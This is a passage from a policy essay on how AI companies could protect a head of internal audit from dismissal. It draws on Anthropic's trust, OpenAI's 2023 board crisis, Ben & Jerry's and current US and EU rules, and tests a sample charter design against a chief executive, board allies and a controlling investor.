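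*Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) reports that the company's registration statement denies the trustees any authority over day-to-day management or strategy. If the board dismissed the head of audit today, the trust could replace some of the directors who had voted to dismiss her, but it could not keep her in the job. In 2023 the charter entitled the trustees to advance notice of certain key actions by the board, but the dismissal of one auditor probably would not have qualified.

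The trust can also lose its majority when one of its seats is vacant. *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026) reports that in October 2026, before the listing, one of the trust's four board seats was empty and the chief executive, Dario Amodei, could break a tie. If the remaining six directors had split evenly over a dismissal, he would have decided it. The board's chair, Daniela Amodei, is the company's president and his sister. A head of audit with a finding about the chief executive should therefore go to the audit committee or to a director whom the trust elected.

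### Schuett's case for an internal auditor

Neither the foundation nor the trust can open a log file without help from someone inside the company. Schuett would fill that gap with internal audit, and bases the argument on five problems in governing advanced AI:

- Dangerous capabilities can appear unpredictably, and developers may not notice them.
- Developers find it hard to stop a model from causing harm once they have deployed it.
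- Models can spread quickly.
- The risks are inherently hard to assess.
- In 2023, developers did not seem to follow best practices in managing risk.

The first four also affect what kind of protection an auditor needs. If a dangerous model can spread within days, a court order that reinstates the auditor's access a year later does almost nothing to protect the public, even if it helps her. Because the risks are hard to assess, a chief executive can usually find a competent engineer who disagrees with the auditor, so a rule that allows dismissal for incompetence should not treat a disputed judgement as proof of incompetence.

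Even if a company's safety researchers test every model and outside evaluators repeat some of the tests, those tests measure what a model can do. They would not reveal that staff had later switched off a promised control, because that is a fact about the company. *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* treats whether audits should cover the company as well as its models as one of the main questions to settle. Another is how often to audit, since infrequent audits go out of date and constant ones disrupt everyone's work. The paper leaves to future research exactly how the work of auditors, safety teams and outside evaluators should fit together.

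### What current rules ask of AI companies

In the United States, the White House accord comes closest to requiring internal audit at AI companies. *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (Reuters, 2026) reports that minimum standards for internal controls are due by 31 January 2027, after the 31 December deadline for internal teams and outside auditors. Those standards would be an obvious place to set out who may dismiss the internal team, even with a modest rule such as requiring approval by the independent board committee.

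The SEC's rules on outside auditors offer a model for protecting a head of internal audit. A listed company that dismisses its accounting firm must disclose this within four business days, along with any recent disagreements between them. It must also ask the firm for a letter stating whether the firm agrees with the company's account, and file the letter publicly. The company is still free to change auditors. The SEC has no such rule for a head of internal audit, who can leave without public notice, but extending the existing rule to her would cost companies almost nothing.

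AI companies can voluntarily sign the European Union's 2025 code of practice for general-purpose AI to show that they comply with the AI Act, and OpenAI and Anthropic have both signed. Under the code, developers of the most capable models should make someone, such as a chief audit executive, responsible for assurance about how the company manages severe risks. That person should have the support of an internal audit function or an equivalent, and should report to the directors in their supervisory role or to another independent body. Signatories also promise not to retaliate against workers who tell the authorities about such risks. But under the code, each company decides who may remove the head of audit and on what grounds.

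The draft SAFE AI Act in the US Congress would put government evaluators inside AI companies. Because they would be government employees, a company's chief executive could not dismiss them or cut their bonuses, a risk that most of the other devices only reduce. According to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Transformer, 2026), the draft has one Republican backer, and most of its measures would start 18 months after it became law.

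An evaluator would still have a principal, because she would work for a new regulator in the Commerce Department. After *Slaughter*, the President could almost certainly dismiss that regulator's head at will. Congress could probably protect the evaluator's own job if she only examined and reported, but that protection would be harder to defend if she could also block a release. Either way, her superiors could reassign her or hold back her report.

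A company with both an evaluator and a protected head of audit would be harder to corrupt than one with either alone. To bury a finding, the chief executive would have to silence the head of audit and get the government to silence the evaluator. This stops working if the company and the White House want the same thing, such as releasing a model before a Chinese competitor does. Mowshowitz reads Anthropic's registration statement as accepting embedded evaluators without waiting for the rest of the industry, but a company that admits evaluators voluntarily can presumably also ask them to leave.

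### One design for the running example

Suppose that the AI company in the running example decides to protect its head of audit better than any of these rules require. It is a Delaware corporation with nine directors, five of whom vote as the chief executive wishes. Before any of this trouble began, it put four provisions in its charter:

1. The board elects the head of audit for a five-year term, and an independent trust alone decides whether she gets a second one.
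2. The company may dismiss her only for misconduct, neglect of duty, incapacity or proven incompetence, after giving her written reasons and a chance to reply.
3. The trust must consent to the dismissal in writing. This right belongs to the trust's own class of stock, which also votes separately on any merger.
4. "Dismissal" includes abolishing her post, giving her work to someone else, cutting her pay or budget, and denying her access to records.

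The head of audit's employment contract pays her $500,000 a year for the full term. She can bring a claim for retaliation over any report covered by California's SB 53 or, if the company's shares trade publicly, by section 806 of the Sarbanes-Oxley Act. Each charter provision relies on a power that Delaware law seems to allow, but no Delaware judge has ruled on a charter that combines them.

### A chief executive who acts alone

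Suppose the chief executive learns that the head of audit has found emails about a disabled control. He sends her a letter of dismissal, and the IT department closes her account.

The letter has no legal effect, because the charter gives him no power to dismiss her. She can ask the Court of Chancery to confirm that she still holds the post. He also acted without the board, which gives her strong evidence for a retaliation claim, especially if she had already reported what she found.

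But the head of audit has lost her access. The IT staff work for the chief executive and will probably do as he asks, just as agency staff locked out the inspectors general in January 2025. Even a fast lawsuit takes weeks, and someone could delete the logs in an afternoon, so she may lose the evidence even though she keeps her title and salary. The company can remove most of this risk in advance by keeping a copy of its safety logs that no executive can alter and by letting the chair of the audit committee order the IT department to restore her account. She might then be locked out only for a weekend.

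### Five directors out of nine

The chief executive now persuades his five allies on the board to resolve that the head of audit has neglected her duties by submitting two reports late. They ask the trust for its consent. The trustees read her draft report, hear from her and refuse.

The head of audit stays in her job and keeps her access. The five directors could ask a court to declare that the trustees acted in bad faith, but trustees who read the evidence and gave an honest reason would probably win. The directors also cannot repeal the charter provision by themselves.

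The outcome would be quite different if the trust had only a right to be told. When Unilever bought the ice cream maker Ben & Jerry's in 2000, it accepted a board of independent directors to protect the brand's social mission. Unilever later removed the brand's chief executive, David Stever, and Ben & Jerry's accused it of punishing him for supporting the brand's political activism. Gioino reports that Unilever had "informed the Independent Board" of the change, but this did not keep Stever in his job.

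Protecting the head of audit's job does not make the directors act on her findings. They can decide that the risk of running the model without the control is acceptable. Under the IIA's Standards, an auditor who thinks the company has accepted too much risk should tell the board, but she isn't responsible for resolving the matter. She would then depend on someone else to take it up. The trust could replace any directors it elects, and if the company broke its own published safety framework, she could take the finding to California's Attorney General.

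At Anthropic, any majority of a full board would have to include at least one director whom the trust elected and could remove. A trust that elects directors is therefore considerably stronger than one with only a consent right. At OpenAI, the foundation could replace the whole board, but the foundation directors making that decision would mostly be replacing themselves.

### A stockholder who can change the charter

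Suppose the chief executive's main investor holds 60 per cent of the votes and wants to remove the head of audit. The investor can fill the board with people who agree with him, have them propose repealing the four provisions, and win the general stockholder vote. The trust then votes as a separate class and blocks the repeal.

He would next look for a way around the trust. He could merge the company into one whose charter lacks the provisions, but the trust has a vote on mergers. He could instead move the work on new models to an affiliate with a different charter, leaving the head of audit with only a shell to audit. The design does not prevent this, so it needs another provision extending her authority to every affiliate that develops or runs the company's models.

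Unilever treated the independent directors of its subsidiary Ben & Jerry's in much the same way. In 2021 the directors announced that Ben & Jerry's would not renew the licence of its Israeli distributor. Unilever overrode them in 2022 by giving the distributor permanent rights to sell the ice cream in Israel and the territories it controls, and later spun off its ice cream businesses. In a paper Gioino describes, the Harvard scholars Jesse Fried and Idan Reiter conclude that the directors brought about exactly what they had tried to stop.

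The investor might also be able to end the trust itself. Outsiders can't easily tell who could do this at Anthropic. Before the listing, a supermajority of investors could terminate the trust, according to Fried and Reiter, but loops found no such override in the charter then in force and inferred that it must be in the trust agreement, which Anthropic has not published. The registration statement has since added Class E stock, which lets employees vote on certain limited matters, and Mowshowitz concludes that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust.

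Fried regards the investors' override as a strength because trustees who know investors can dismiss them will push the company in their preferred direction but won't go too far. Unilever, by contrast, could not easily get rid of its independent directors. His argument is good for trustees who want to run the business, but weaker for trustees who only decide whether an auditor keeps her job, because their worst mistake would be keeping a bad auditor for a few years. An override also lets the people she accuses remove her protection, with the help of colleagues whose shares may fall if her finding becomes public. A company that wants an override could at least suspend it while she is investigating anyone whose votes would count.

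How much this matters depends on who the controlling stockholder is. Mark Zuckerberg holds a majority of the votes at Meta by himself. Anthropic's chief executive would need most of his co-founders to agree with him. Lichtenberg explains that if the founders cannot agree, their special share votes in the same proportions as the public's shares. The share disappears once the group has had fewer than three founders for 90 days. After that, the trust would elect the majority of the board with no founders' block to balance it.

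If the investor succeeds at a listed company, the head of audit would probably have a few weeks before the charter amendment takes effect, and the public would know, because the company must first send its stockholders a description of it. At a private company, holders of a majority can often approve an amendment in writing on the same day. Her contract would entitle her to at most $2.5 million. For comparison, Zinner reports that Anthropic expects to keep about $117 billion from its share offering and a private sale alongside it.

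### Removing her without a dismissal

A careful chief executive would not dismiss the head of audit at all. He has quieter methods, and each has a respectable explanation.

| What the company does | The reason it can give | How the charter responds | What she is left with |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abolishes her post | Reorganisation | Counts it as dismissal, so the company needs cause and the trust's consent | Her job, even if the reorganisation is genuine |
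| Hires an outside firm for part of her work | Specialist skills | Unclear, unless the charter lets her choose the firm | Her title and the less sensitive audits |
| Restricts her access | Information security | Counts it as dismissal, but only if she notices | Whatever she had already read |
| Cuts her budget | Savings | Counts it as dismissal | Her budget, though inflation shrinks it |
| Waits for her term to end | None needed | Lets the trust alone reappoint her | A second term, if the trustees want her |

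The first row shows a flaw in the design. The charter's list of causes does not include a genuine reorganisation, so the company could not close her department even if the trust agreed it should. The charter could follow the German rule for data protection officers by adding that cause, and let the trust judge whether a reorganisation is genuine.

Outsourcing audits is harder to police than abolishing the audit team, because some outsourcing is sensible. An internal team may have no one who understands how engineers train a particular kind of model. But the chief executive could pick the firm, give it the audits most likely to embarrass him, and have it report to him. The firm would want its contract renewed, and SB 53 does not protect its staff, because they are contractors. The head of audit should therefore choose any outside firm herself, and the firm should report only to her and the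 audit committee.

Restricting her access is probably the most dangerous of these methods. AI companies have good reason to limit who can reach their most advanced models, because a thief who copied a model's weights (the numbers that determine how it behaves) would have the model. A chief executive can therefore cite security as the reason for cutting off an auditor, and sometimes be right. But to find out whether someone disabled a control, the auditor needs only the records of who changed which settings and when, which are much less valuable to a thief than the weights. The charter could guarantee her access to these records and require anyone who denies her access to anything else to send the reason to the audit committee and the trust within a day.

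The head of audit may also need someone else to enforce these guarantees. Unlike a director, she has no statutory right to inspect the company's records. If the company ignores the charter, giving the trust an express right to sue as a stockholder would be safer than relying on her to sue her own employer.

### OpenAI dismisses its chief executive

All of these tests assume that people will obey a valid legal decision. On 17 November 2023, OpenAI's board dismissed Altman and announced that he had not been "consistently candid" with it. The directors then ran the nonprofit that controlled the business and clearly had the power to remove him. Nearly all of the company's 770 employees threatened to leave for Microsoft, and investors pressed for his return. Four days later he was back, and most of the directors who had removed him were leaving the board.

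Accounts differ on why the directors dismissed Altman. Gioino cites reports that safety concerns were part of the reason, while Stokel-Walker notes that an independent review attributed the dismissal to a breakdown in trust and not to safety. Fried thinks the directors achieved the opposite of their aim, since Altman returned and the directors and researchers who worried most about safety left. He is right about the result, but the directors also handled the dismissal badly by giving the staff almost no explanation. The episode therefore doesn't show what employees would have done if they had seen detailed evidence of misconduct.

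Altman kept his job because people OpenAI could not easily do without were willing to leave with him. Few engineers would resign over the dismissal of a head of audit, and many own shares that might lose value if her report delayed a release. The worked design's trust would have to protect her against the wishes of some of the company's most valuable people.

The events at OpenAI in 2023 also make the head of audit's findings less threatening to a chief executive. Her report on the disabled control is most powerful if the directors might dismiss him over it, but directors who remember those events may prefer a warning or a smaller bonus, even when the evidence is good. She can make them more willing to dismiss him by giving them a documented account, with the logs and emails attached, that they could show to employees and investors before a rumour reached them. OpenAI's board did not offer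 its staff such an account.

The trustees have an easier task than OpenAI's directors, who had to remove a chief executive and then run the company without him. Trustees who refuse to approve an auditor's dismissal only have to leave things as they are. Employees could still threaten to leave unless the trustees approved it, but they would be making that threat to get an auditor dismissed, and they would have to explain publicly why her report was worth resigning over.
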